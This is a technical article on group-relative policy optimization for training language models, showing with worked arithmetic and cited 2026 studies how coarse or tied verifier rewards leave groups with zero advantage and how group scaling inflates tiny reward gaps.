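# How coarse and tied rewards distort group-relative policy optimization

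## How group-relative policy optimization turns scores into updates

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for improving language models after their initial training. At each step, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a scorer grades them. The algorithm then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to improve a seven-billion-parameter model at mathematics while using less memory than the standard algorithm. GRPO has since become the usual choice for training open models to reason. Because it compares scores within a group, it depends on the answers to a prompt receiving different scores, but many of the scorers developers use with it can give only two, right and wrong.

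### Sampling and scoring

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. GRPO samples G answers to each prompt, where G is the group size. Shao and colleagues used a group size of 64. DeepSeek-R1, the January 2025 reasoning model that made GRPO popular, used 16, according to the *TRL documentation*, the manual for Hugging Face's open training library. Olmo 3, an open model from late 2025, used 8, according to Wolfe's *GRPO++*. Sampling usually took the large majority of the time in each training step in Verma's small-cluster experiments (*What Broke & Why*, 2026), because it is the only stage that has to proceed token by token.

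A verifier, the program or model that scores answers, then gives each answer a numerical reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) lists the common kinds: a program that compares final answers or symbolic forms for mathematics, tests for code, and a parser or schema for structured output. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A plain text comparison can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected notation, and Wolfe notes that some developers ask a second language model whether two answers are equivalent. For tasks with no answer that a program could check, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses a language model that grades against a written rubric, and it keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify.

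### From rewards to advantages

GRPO converts each reward into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + epsilon)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, and mean is the average of the G rewards in the group. The standard deviation, std, measures how widely those rewards spread around the mean. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. Epsilon is a small positive constant. A_i is the advantage of answer i, the number that multiplies its gradient.

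Shao and colleagues wrote the formula without epsilon. Programmers add it because a group of equal rewards has a standard deviation of zero, and dividing zero by zero produces a "not a number" value that can spread through the rest of the calculation. Lambert's *Lecture 4*, from a course on post-training, lists such groups among the bugs that let a run continue while the model learns the wrong thing. Lambert's code sets epsilon to 0.0001, and Verma's sets it to 0.000001.

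The remaining step changes the model's weights. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. The gradient of that logarithm is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the answer's probability fastest. GRPO multiplies each answer's gradient by its advantage and averages over the group:

update = (1/G) × the sum over i of A_i × ∇ log π(y_i | x)

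Here x is the prompt, y_i is answer i, π(y_i | x) is the probability the model gives that answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. (The original version also divides each answer's sum by its length in tokens.) A positive advantage makes the answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a decisive step of reasoning gets the same credit as a filler phrase. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, regard this as the method's main weakness on problems with many steps.

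Subtracting the mean reduces noise. Suppose a verifier gave 101 points to right answers and 100 to wrong ones. Without the subtraction, the update would push up every sampled answer with almost the same force, and luck in the sampling would largely decide which answers gained. Subtracting the mean leaves only the effect of the one-point difference. A quantity subtracted in this way is called a baseline. A baseline b leaves the average direction of the update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the answer being scored. Mishra and colleagues include the short proof. Averaged over all the answers the model could give, b × ∇ log π equals b times the gradient of the sum of their probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

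Strictly, the group mean breaks the condition, since r_i is one of the rewards in the average. Bay and Yearick show that this does no harm, because r_i − mean is exactly (G − 1)/G times the difference between r_i and the average of the *other* rewards, which is a proper baseline. For a group of eight, the factor is 7/8, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

Comparing answers to the same prompt also controls for the prompt's difficulty. In Verma's example, a score of 0.7 could be good for a hard question or poor for an easy one, and the other answers in the group show which. Dividing by the standard deviation also puts all groups on one scale, whatever the units of the reward. Unlike the subtraction, the division changes what the training optimizes. Some later variants leave it out, and Hugging Face provides a setting to turn it off.

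### The value model, the clip and the KL penalty

GRPO modifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind most early training of chat models on human feedback. In PPO, the baseline comes from a second neural network, the value model or critic, which predicts the reward that the model being trained (the "policy") is likely to receive. Shao and colleagues dropped the value model because it is typically about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation, and because it is hard to train well. It has to be accurate at every token, but the scorer usually gives a reward only at the end of an answer.

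By Lambert's figures, the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. PPO keeps four models of that size in memory: the policy, the value model, a frozen reference copy and a reward model. Together they take up about 56 gigabytes before any gradients. GRPO doesn't need the value model, and it doesn't need the reward model either if a program does the scoring. But it needs many answers per prompt, while PPO typically samples one.

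GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Training software often takes several update steps on one batch of answers, and after the first step the model differs slightly from the one that generated them. For each token, GRPO divides the probability under the current model by the probability under the model that generated the answer, then multiplies the advantage by this ratio. Once the advantage has pushed the ratio outside a band around 1, commonly 0.8 to 1.2, the token stops contributing to the gradient. This clipping restrains how far one batch can move the model, but it doesn't cap the advantage itself, and it has no effect on the first step, when every ratio equals 1. Lambert points out that it therefore never acts when each batch gets only one update, which is how Shao and colleagues trained.

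A separate term, the KL penalty, discourages drift over the whole run. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and GRPO penalizes the current model's divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was when this training began. PPO commonly subtracts the penalty from the reward. Shao and colleagues made it a separate term in the objective, so that the advantages come from the rewards alone. They gave it a weight of 0.04; for DeepSeek-R1 the weight was 0.001, according to Hugging Face. Developers of reasoning models now often omit the penalty, Wolfe reports, because a model that learns to reason at length may have to move far from where it started. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which used GRPO to train a model that writes reports on CT scans, also omitted it.

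### DeepSeekMath and what came after

Shao and colleagues took a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions and trained it with GRPO on about 144,000 questions related to two benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training questions. A trained reward model scored the answers by degree, so exact ties would have been rare. Ties became common when developers moved to verifiers that only mark answers right or wrong.

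Research in this field often reports pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer to a question has an independent chance p of being correct, pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For a problem that a model solves 5% of the time, pass@1 is 0.05 but pass@16 is about 0.56. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k at large k shows whether the model can produce a correct answer at all. Shao and colleagues found that GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers but not pass@k. They took this as a sign that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding to the model's fundamental abilities.

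GRPO became widely used after DeepSeek-R1. Wolfe describes it as the algorithm behind most open-source reasoning models, and Bay and Yearick call it the "workhorse" of training with verifiable rewards. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable control of 6G radio networks, calls it the "de facto" choice for reasoning. These descriptions are based mainly on models whose developers publish their methods.

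GRPO's place in training has shifted, though, and Lambert and Timbers (2026) trace the change through DeepSeek's models in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*. For version 3.2, in December 2025, the company trained six specialist models by reinforcement learning, distilled them into one and finished with a single GRPO stage on mixed tasks. For *DeepSeek-V4*, in April 2026, it again trained specialists with GRPO, this time more than ten, but replaced the mixed stage with distillation, in which one general model learns to match the specialists' output probabilities on text that the general model writes. Lambert and Timbers found similar distillation in other 2026 recipes, though not in all. Reinforcement learning still produces the specialists, so a fault in GRPO can still reach the final model through them.

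### Three groups of eight

For a prompt with four correct and four incorrect answers, the rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. Ignoring the tiny epsilon, a correct answer gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and an incorrect one gets (0 − 0.5)/0.5 = −1. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, with equal weight.

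Suppose instead that all eight answers receive the same reward, whether 0, 1 or 0.7. Each reward equals the mean, so all eight advantages are 0. The group contributes nothing to the update except the KL penalty, if the run has one.

If seven answers receive 1 and the eighth receives 0.99, the mean is 0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033. Seven rewards lie 0.00125 above the mean, and one lies 0.00875 below it. The seven better answers therefore get about +0.38 each, and the eighth gets about −2.65. This penalty is more than two and a half times as large as the one for a plainly wrong answer in the evenly split group, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

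The exact figures vary a little with the software. Some programs divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G when computing the standard deviation, which changes ±1 to ±0.94 and −2.65 to −2.47. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives +3.75 for a lone success among sixteen answers, which is the figure for G − 1. Dividing by G would give +3.87. An epsilon of 0.0001 also shrinks the advantage in the nearly tied group from −2.65 to −2.57.

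Coarse rewards make both problems likely. A verifier that scores answers only as right or wrong, or as a whole number from 1 to 5, will often give every answer in a group the same score, so the computation spent on those answers doesn't teach the model which to prefer. If the answers are equal except for a small side score, such as a bonus for tidy formatting, the model receives a full-strength update based on a trivial difference. How often a whole group ties depends on the model's chance of success at the prompt, the number of answers in the group, and the number of different scores the verifier can award.

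## Estimating how often rewards will tie

A developer can estimate the share of tied groups before training starts by using the probability, for each prompt, that a single answer receives each possible reward.

### The chance of a tie

Let q_l be the probability that an answer to a given prompt receives reward level l. The software samples the G answers independently, so all of them receive level l with probability q_l^G. A group cannot tie at two levels at once, so the probabilities for the separate levels add up:

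P(group ties) = the sum over l of q_l^G

Setting G to 2 gives the chance that two answers tie, which is also the expected share of tied pairs inside a larger group:

P(pair ties) = the sum over l of q_l^2

If a verifier marks answers only right or wrong and the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers ties with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. In groups of eight, a prompt that the model solves half the time ties only 0.8% of the time. The tie rate rises to 43% at 90% success, where almost all ties are groups with every answer right, and to 66% at 5% success, where almost all are groups with every answer wrong. For very hard prompts, *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) approximates the chance of a mixed group, one with both right and wrong answers, as G × p. A prompt with a 1% success rate therefore produces a mixed group of eight only about 8% of the time.

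Adding score levels prevents fewer ties when a judge uses some scores much more than others, as judges tend to do. Suppose a language model grades answers from 1 to 5 and awards those scores with probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. In groups of eight, 6% tie fully, and nearly all of those consist of eight 4s. However, 52% of pairs tie, so about half of the comparisons within a typical group don't show which answer is better. A right-or-wrong verifier ties 50% of pairs in its best case, when the policy answers the prompt correctly half the time, so this five-level rubric separates answers slightly less often. The expected number of different scores in a group is the sum over l of 1 − (1 − q_l)^G, where q_l is the probability of score l and G is the group size, which comes to 2.8 here.

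### Why average accuracy gives too low an estimate

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. When prompts differ in difficulty, applying it to the model's average accuracy underestimates the tie rate. Suppose a model solves half of its prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%, for which the formula gives a tie rate of 0.8% at G = 8. The actual tie rate is 66% for every prompt.

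Calculating the tie rate from average accuracy can underestimate it because the curve p^G + (1 − p)^G is convex. It is high at both ends and low in the middle, and a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least its value at the average input. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that the true tie rate is never below the one calculated from average accuracy, and that the guaranteed gap grows with the variance of the success rates. The same argument applies to verifiers with more levels, since each term q_l^G is also convex.

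Groups can tie much more often than the model's accuracy would predict. Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with groups of four. The untrained model's accuracy of about 25% would predict ties in 32% of groups, but 69% tied in the run they logged.

Estimating each prompt's success rate from a handful of answers overstates the tie rate, whereas using average accuracy understates it. In a separate measurement at G = 2, Nie and colleagues estimated a success rate of 0 for 57.5% of prompts and 1 for another 22.5%. The overall average was 32.5%, so the remaining 20% of prompts averaged one half, which is consistent with each having two answers, one of them right. Counting ties directly then gives a rate of 80%, compared with the 56% predicted from average accuracy. Nie and colleagues report 90%, which is what the formula gives if it assigns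 a 50% chance of a tie to prompts whose two answers differed.

Counting ties directly avoids both errors. If a pilot has n answers to a prompt and k of them are correct, the chance that G answers drawn from that pool all agree is

[C(k, G) + C(n − k, G)] / C(n, G)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Bay and Yearick drew groups in this way from 64 recorded answers per problem. At G = 8 they found a tie rate of 43%, against 44% from the formula with estimated success rates, so with 64 answers the choice of method hardly matters.

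A pilot that samples exactly G answers per prompt is even simpler. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) has the untrained model answer every prompt eight times and sorts the prompts into nine bins by the number of correct answers, from zero to eight. Prompts in the first and last bins have tied rewards.

The same pilot answers can also be used to compare rewards. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search engine would find the passage with the answer. Before training, they sampled eight rewrites per question, ran the searches once and applied every candidate reward to the same results. A reward of 1 for finding the answer and 0 for missing it tied in 93.5% of groups. A stepped reward with several bands tied in 82.5%, and continuous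 scores tied in 55% to 59%.

Average accuracy would have been a poor guide here too. Rewrites from a model prompted with a few examples succeeded on 68% of questions by a top-three standard and 81% by a top-ten standard. Those averages predict tie rates of only 5% and 18%. Ties were more common than that, evidently because a search's success depended much more on the question than on its wording. The continuous scores probably still tied so often because many rewrites were identical or retrieved the same passages, and no reward based on those passages can separate such rewrites.

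### Proof checkers and logic solvers

Verifiers based on formal logic are especially prone to ties, because they give one verdict on a whole answer and a single error fails it. The most common example is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) counts a proof as correct only if Lean compiles it without errors, no step remains unproved, and the output contains the target statement word for word. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that once one tactic (a command that carries out a proof step) fails, all the steps after it are invalid. A proof that fails at its last step therefore gets the same zero as one that fails at its first, so eight attempts at a hard theorem can tie even if each fails in a different way.

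Some formal statements have no proof, or none that the model can find. Their success probability is zero, so their rewards tie at every group size. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) started from about 140,000 theorem statements that software had translated into Lean from ordinary mathematical language. For training, it kept about 10,000 for which an earlier, very compute-intensive search had found proofs.

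Other logic verifiers have three verdicts. The model writes a formal expression, and a program first checks whether it can parse the expression and then whether the expression is true. Suppose that 5% of answers to a prompt are unparsable, 90% are parsable but false, and 5% are true. Groups of eight then divide as follows:

| Contents of the group | Calculation | Share of groups |
|---|---|---|
| All eight answers tie, nearly always as false | 0.9^8, plus a negligible amount | 43% |
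| False and unparsable answers, none true | 0.95^8 − 0.9^8 | 23% |
| At least one true answer | 1 − 0.95^8 | 34% |

Of the 57% of groups that produce an update, about two in five contain only unparsable and false answers. The model can learn only syntax from these groups, because the false answers get positive advantages for parsing. A verifier that gave unparsable and false answers the same score would produce ties in 66% of groups. Scoring them separately lowers the tie rate to 43%, but none of the additional untied groups contains a true answer, so a lower tie rate does not always mean more learning about the task. Grading false answers by how many conditions they satisfy is meant to provide a signal about the task in these groups too.

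Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, used a real verifier of this kind to train Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical conjectures by writing a counterexample as a line of Python. One of their two rewards was −1 for an expression that did not parse, +1 for one that refuted the conclusion, and 0 otherwise. Before GRPO, 82% of the model's answers to test conjectures parsed and 41% refuted the conclusion, so the shares were 18%, 41% and 41%. With their group size of four, the formula gives a tie rate of 6%. After GRPO with this reward, the shares were 5%, 36% and 59%, which gives a tie rate of 14%.

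By Jensen's inequality, these are minimum rates, and the actual rates were probably much higher. On a stricter measure, which also required the counterexample to satisfy the conjecture's remaining conditions, the model before GRPO succeeded on 35% of conjectures in one attempt and 64% within eight. If all the conjectures had been equally hard, it would have succeeded on about 97% within eight attempts, so many must have had success rates close to zero.

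Ties are also common when the model has to choose one action from a short list. Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, trained a model to operate phone apps. The score for a tap can depend on its distance from the target, so those rewards spread out. Pressing the back button or ending the task is either right or wrong, and the rewards for these actions clustered near 0 and 1.

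### Measured tie rates

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun et al., 2026) provides the largest set of comparable measurements, taken from six Qwen2.5 models trained on competition mathematics. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (Chen, Jiang et al., 2026) covers rewards without a fixed answer key. In that study, a model learned to write its own grading rubrics while a second, frozen model applied them. The table lists the rates from both papers beside those from the other studies.

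| Study | Model | Task | G | Tied groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | GSM8K | 4 | 69% |
| Bay and Yearick | Llama-3.1-8B | Big-Math | 8 | 44% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | MATH, intermediate difficulty | 8 | 28–45% |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Mixed prompts, learned rubrics | 8 | 27–44% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | Search queries, hit or miss | 8 | 93.5% |

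The 69% figure covers 800 groups from a single training run. Bay and Yearick calculated the Big-Math figure from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 problems, not from a training run. On the same data, the tie rate falls slowly as groups grow, from 59% at G = 4 to 32% at G = 16 and 17% at G = 64. They describe 11.2% of the problems as tied at every group size because the model solved them either never or always in 64 attempts. This somewhat overstates how many problems always tie, since a problem with a 1% success rate has a 53% chance of showing no success in 64 attempts.

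In He and colleagues' experiments, the smallest model had the highest tie rate, 45%, and the largest had the lowest, 28%. The most surprising result is for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which they had also used to select the training problems, keeping those it solved 30% to 50% of the time. Such problems should tie in at most 6% of groups of eight, but 40% of the model's groups tied. Improvement during training could explain the 15% of groups that were all correct, but not the 25% that were all wrong. Selection on noisy estimates would explain both, because a problem that the model solves very rarely or almost always can fall in the 30% to 50% range by chance. Ties were also common outside mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter coding model tied in 41% of groups on short Python problems scored by unit tests.

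The learned rubrics produced ties in 27% to 44% of groups of eight, much more than the 6% in the five-level example above. If all prompts were alike, these rates would mean that the judge gave its most common score to 85–90% of answers. Chen and colleagues point out that ties can come from weak rubrics or from answers that hardly differ. To tell these apart, they measure how many three-word sequences the answers share and use a text-encoding model to estimate how close the answers are in meaning. If varied answers tie, they attribute the tie to the rubric. With their own training method, which retrains the rubric writer on those cases, 24.5% of groups still tied, mostly because all the answers scored near the top.

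Tie rates also rise or fall during training, depending on which kind of tie dominates. Nie and colleagues' model began with mostly all-wrong groups, and often more than 75% of groups tied, but the rate fell as the model learned. Where all-right groups dominate, learning raises the tie rate. Bay and Yearick simulated training on 6,000 prompts, representing the model's ability on each prompt by a single adjustable number, and the tie rate rose towards 100% as the simulated model mastered the prompts. Chen and colleagues' first set of rubrics gave tied rewards in 27% to 32% of groups up to step 800 and in 44% at step 1,000.

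Hu and colleagues saw a similar trend in their phone agent, although they counted answers instead of groups. The share of answers with an advantage within 0.01 of zero rose from 14% to 48%. Some of those answers may have come from untied groups, because a partly graded reward can happen to equal the group's mean.

### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He et al. call the tie rate the Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) and define it as the share of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below a threshold, typically 0.000001. Measuring it takes almost no extra computation, since GRPO already calculates the standard deviations. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses the complement, the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group.

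To test whether the ACR predicts how well training will go, He and colleagues ran 245 configurations, combining five model sizes, seven levels of problem difficulty and seven group sizes. They averaged the ACR over the first 100 steps of each run and compared it with final accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. The correlation was −0.785, which gives an R² of 0.617: a straight line based on early ACR accounts for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The line was

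final accuracy (%) = 51.4 − 29.6 × ACR

so a run whose early tie rate was ten percentage points higher ended about three points lower.

This makes the ACR a useful early warning, but it does not show how much of the lost accuracy the ties caused. A weak model on hard problems will produce many all-wrong groups, and it would finish with low accuracy even if ties did no harm. The 245 runs varied both model size and difficulty, and the single fitted line does not separate their effects from the effect of ties. Accuracy also depends heavily on other factors. In two of the main runs with similar tie rates, Qwen2.5-3B (37% ties) finished at 36.8% on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (40% ties) finished at 58.6%.

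Other results in the same paper are mixed. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the ACR from 46% to 8%, but accuracy was highest at 0.3 to 0.5, so fewer ties did not always mean better training. When they varied problem difficulty, the ACR exceeded 45% for both the easiest and the hardest problems and was about 30% in the middle, where training worked best. The result for easy problems suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation, although easy problems may also teach less for other reasons.

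Better evidence that ties cause harm comes from experiments that change how the algorithm computes advantages while keeping the model and problems the same. He and colleagues added made-up rewards ("virtual samples") only to tied groups so that those groups could contribute to the update, and accuracy rose. Nie and colleagues also raised accuracy by giving every right answer +1 and every wrong answer −1 (the "Sign advantage"), but this changes the advantages in mixed groups too, so tied groups may not account for the whole gain. Ties therefore seem to reduce learning, but the R² of 0.617 doesn't measure by how much.

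### What to log

Verma advises developers to log the tie rate from the first training step, because the range of prompts the model can still learn from shrinks as it improves, while other measurements can look normal. The log should separate all-right groups from all-wrong groups, because they call for different responses. Of Nie and colleagues' 800 groups, 54.75% were all wrong and 14.5% all right, so most of the tied groups came from problems too hard for the model. A high all-wrong rate can also mean that the verifier is rejecting correct answers, which a developer can check by reading a few rejected answers. A high all-right rate means that the model has mastered many of its prompts. With a graded reward, groups can also tie at a middle score, and the log should count those separately.

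The number of distinct reward values per group is also worth logging. In the five-level example it should average about 2.8. If it falls towards 1, the judge is losing its ability to separate answers, and this shows up before full ties become common. With a three-valued logic verifier, a group of false and unparsable answers has the same count as a group of false and true answers, so the log should also include the share of groups that contain a true answer.

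Side scores, such as a formatting bonus, can also hide ties in correctness. The earlier group of seven 1s and one 0.99 has a standard deviation far above He and colleagues' threshold, so the ACR counts it as untied even if all eight answers are equally correct. When the reward includes a side score, developers should compute the tie rate both for the total reward and for correctness alone. The difference is the share of groups in which only the side score drives the update.

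## What ties and near-ties do to the size of an update

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score. When all the scores are equal, this leaves only zeros, so the group has no effect on the model. GRPO then divides the centred rewards by the group's own standard deviation, a step called group scaling. Because of this step, a group whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point can have as much effect as one that contains a serious mistake.

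### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose that k of the G answers in a group are correct and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean reward is k/G, so each correct answer lies 1 − k/G above the mean and each incorrect one lies k/G below it. The standard deviation, written σ, is then

σ = sqrt(k × (G − k)) / G

Dividing the two distances by σ gives the advantages:

correct answer: +sqrt((G − k)/k)

incorrect answer: −sqrt(k/(G − k))

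The rarer kind of answer gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. If one answer in eight is correct, the correct answer gets +2.65 and each of the seven incorrect ones gets −0.38.

The whole update also has a simple form. Let s₊ be the average gradient of the correct answers and s₋ the average gradient of the incorrect ones. The k correct answers together contribute k × sqrt((G − k)/k) × s₊, which equals sqrt(k × (G − k)) × s₊. The incorrect answers contribute s₋ with the same coefficient and a minus sign. GRPO averages over the group, so the sum is divided by G:

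update = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. The difference s₊ − s₋ points towards the correct answers and away from the incorrect ones, and σ multiplies it. Without group scaling, each advantage is σ times as large, so the multiplier becomes σ². The identity applies to the first update on a batch and omits the KL penalty. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive a version with clipping, in which σ multiplies the difference between the average clipped probability ratios of correct and incorrect answers.

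For a group of eight, the values are:

| Correct answers (k) | Advantage if correct | Advantage if incorrect | Multiplier with group scaling (σ) | Multiplier without it (σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
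| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Going from an even split to a single correct answer cuts the multiplier by a third with group scaling and by more than half without it. Group scaling therefore gives lopsided groups more weight than they would otherwise have, but still less than evenly split groups.

On very easy and very hard prompts, only the rare answer gets a larger advantage than answers in an evenly split group, though Verma describes the increase as applying to these prompts in general. With one correct answer in eight, the average absolute advantage is 0.66, compared with 1 in an even split. Relative to training without group scaling, dividing by σ triples the advantages in the lopsided group and doubles them in the even one. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, show that the ratio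 between these two increases is at most G/(2 × sqrt(G − 1)) for a group of G answers. That is 1.51 for groups of eight, which they consider harmless, but the bound grows with group size and reaches 4 at G = 64.

The length of the update depends on both the multiplier and s₊ − s₋, which varies with the prompt, the model and chance. When only one answer is correct, s₊ is the gradient of that single answer, including any accidents of its wording. If the accidental parts of the answers' gradients are independent and equally large, their expected contribution to the update depends only on the average squared advantage. Group scaling sets that average to 1 in every mixed group, so a lopsided group can produce an update about as long as an even group's, but with more noise.

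### Why the size of the gap cancels

The advantages are the same if the two rewards in a group have values other than 0 and 1. Suppose the lower reward is b and the higher one is b + d. Adding b to every reward raises the mean by b, so b cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Multiplying the gap by d multiplies both the distances from the mean and the standard deviation by d, so d cancels when GRPO divides one by the other. Seven scores of 1 and one of 0.99 therefore produce the same advantages as seven scores of 1 and one of 0, shown in the k = 7 row of the table. This enlargement of a small reward difference is called inflation.

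*ViRA* (2026), a paper on agents that work with very high-resolution images, proves two properties that hold for any number of different scores. Adding the same number to all of a group's rewards, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. The average squared advantage is exactly 1 in every group unless all its rewards are tied.

As a result, the same side score can have very different effects in different groups. Suppose a developer adds a bonus of 0.01 for tidy formatting. In a group with four correct and four incorrect answers, if only one correct answer lacks the bonus, its advantage is about 0.02 below that of the other correct answers. If all eight answers are correct and one lacks the bonus, its advantage is 3.02 below that of the others, a gap about 150 times as large.

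Reducing the bonus doesn't help unless it becomes extremely small. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agents earned a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next, with a coefficient of 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1. When every attempt in a group failed, only the bonus and a small penalty for invalid actions distinguished the steps. The enlarged advantages were about 7 to 9 for all three coefficients, with no trend, and all three runs later collapsed.

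Inflation is most harmful when the small differences come from scoring errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise. If a group's answers are about equally good, most of the standard deviation is noise, and dividing by it makes the noise as large as a real difference in quality. In experiments with a learned reward model on open-ended tasks, removing this division improved the quality and variety of answers. Removing it made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise. The problem can also arise when a reward averages people's opinions, since one person's vote may affect the update as much as a unanimous vote would.

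*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where a reward model gives nearly identical scores to the images in a group. It calls the result an "illusory advantage" and writes the length of the gradient as inversely proportional to the standard deviation. That relation, which would make updates grow without limit as scores converge, holds only if the distances from the mean stay fixed. When all the scores move closer together, those distances shrink in proportion to the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same size.

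### What happens close to a tie

At an exact tie all advantages are zero, but the smallest gap makes them full-sized. Epsilon, the small constant in the denominator, turns this jump into a very steep slope. The table shows the advantage of one answer that scores slightly below seven equal ones:

| Gap | No group scaling | Group scaling, epsilon 0.0001 | Group scaling, epsilon 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
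| 1 | −0.875 | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| 0.1 | −0.0875 | −2.64 | −2.65 |
| 0.01 | −0.00875 | −2.57 | −2.64 |
| 0.001 | −0.000875 | −2.03 | −2.64 |
| 0.0001 | −0.0000875 | −0.66 | −2.57 |
| 0.00001 | −0.00000875 | −0.08 | −2.03 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages fall to half their full size when the standard deviation equals epsilon. If one answer in a group of eight gets a different reward from the rest, this happens when the gap is about three times epsilon. An epsilon of 0.000001 is large enough to suppress most rounding errors, since 32-bit arithmetic produces gaps of about 0.0000001 between numbers near 1, but it has almost no effect on a formatting bonus.

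As the variance of the rewards falls, advantages fade only when the standard deviation comes close to epsilon. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) proves that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the length of a prompt's expected gradient is at most a constant times sqrt(p × (1 − p)), where p is the model's chance of success. This bound approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. It describes what happens on average as one kind of answer becomes rare, and does not cover small gaps between scores.

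In a group of eight right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation is 0 if all the rewards tie and at least 0.33 otherwise, so it cannot shrink gradually. Graded rewards can produce any standard deviation in between, and a low value is then a poor sign of a weak update. When the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.003, the advantages are still nearly full-sized, but a developer might conclude that the groups have almost stopped affecting the model.

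### The largest possible advantage

An advantage has an upper limit that depends only on the size of the group. Suppose one reward lies a distance D from the mean. The other G − 1 distances must add up to −D, because the distances from a mean always sum to zero. Their squares add up to the least when all of them are equal, and the total is then D²/(G − 1). The sum of all the squared distances, which is G × σ², must therefore be at least D² + D²/(G − 1), or D² × G/(G − 1). Rearranging gives

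|D|/σ ≤ sqrt(G − 1)

The limit is slightly lower, (G − 1)/sqrt(G), in software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1 instead of G. For a group of eight, this lowers the limit from 2.65 to 2.47.

An advantage reaches the limit only when all the other answers tie, so the most extreme advantages come from groups in which one answer differs from the rest by any amount. In *ViRA*'s example with twelve answers, one answer that scores slightly below the other eleven gets an advantage of −3.32. A wrong answer in an evenly split group gets only −1.

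Larger groups allow larger advantages, but this doesn't make the whole update larger. A lone correct answer has an advantage of +2.65 in a group of eight and +7.94 in a group of 64. But GRPO averages over more answers in the larger group, so the multiplier on s₊ − s₋ falls from 0.33 to 0.12.

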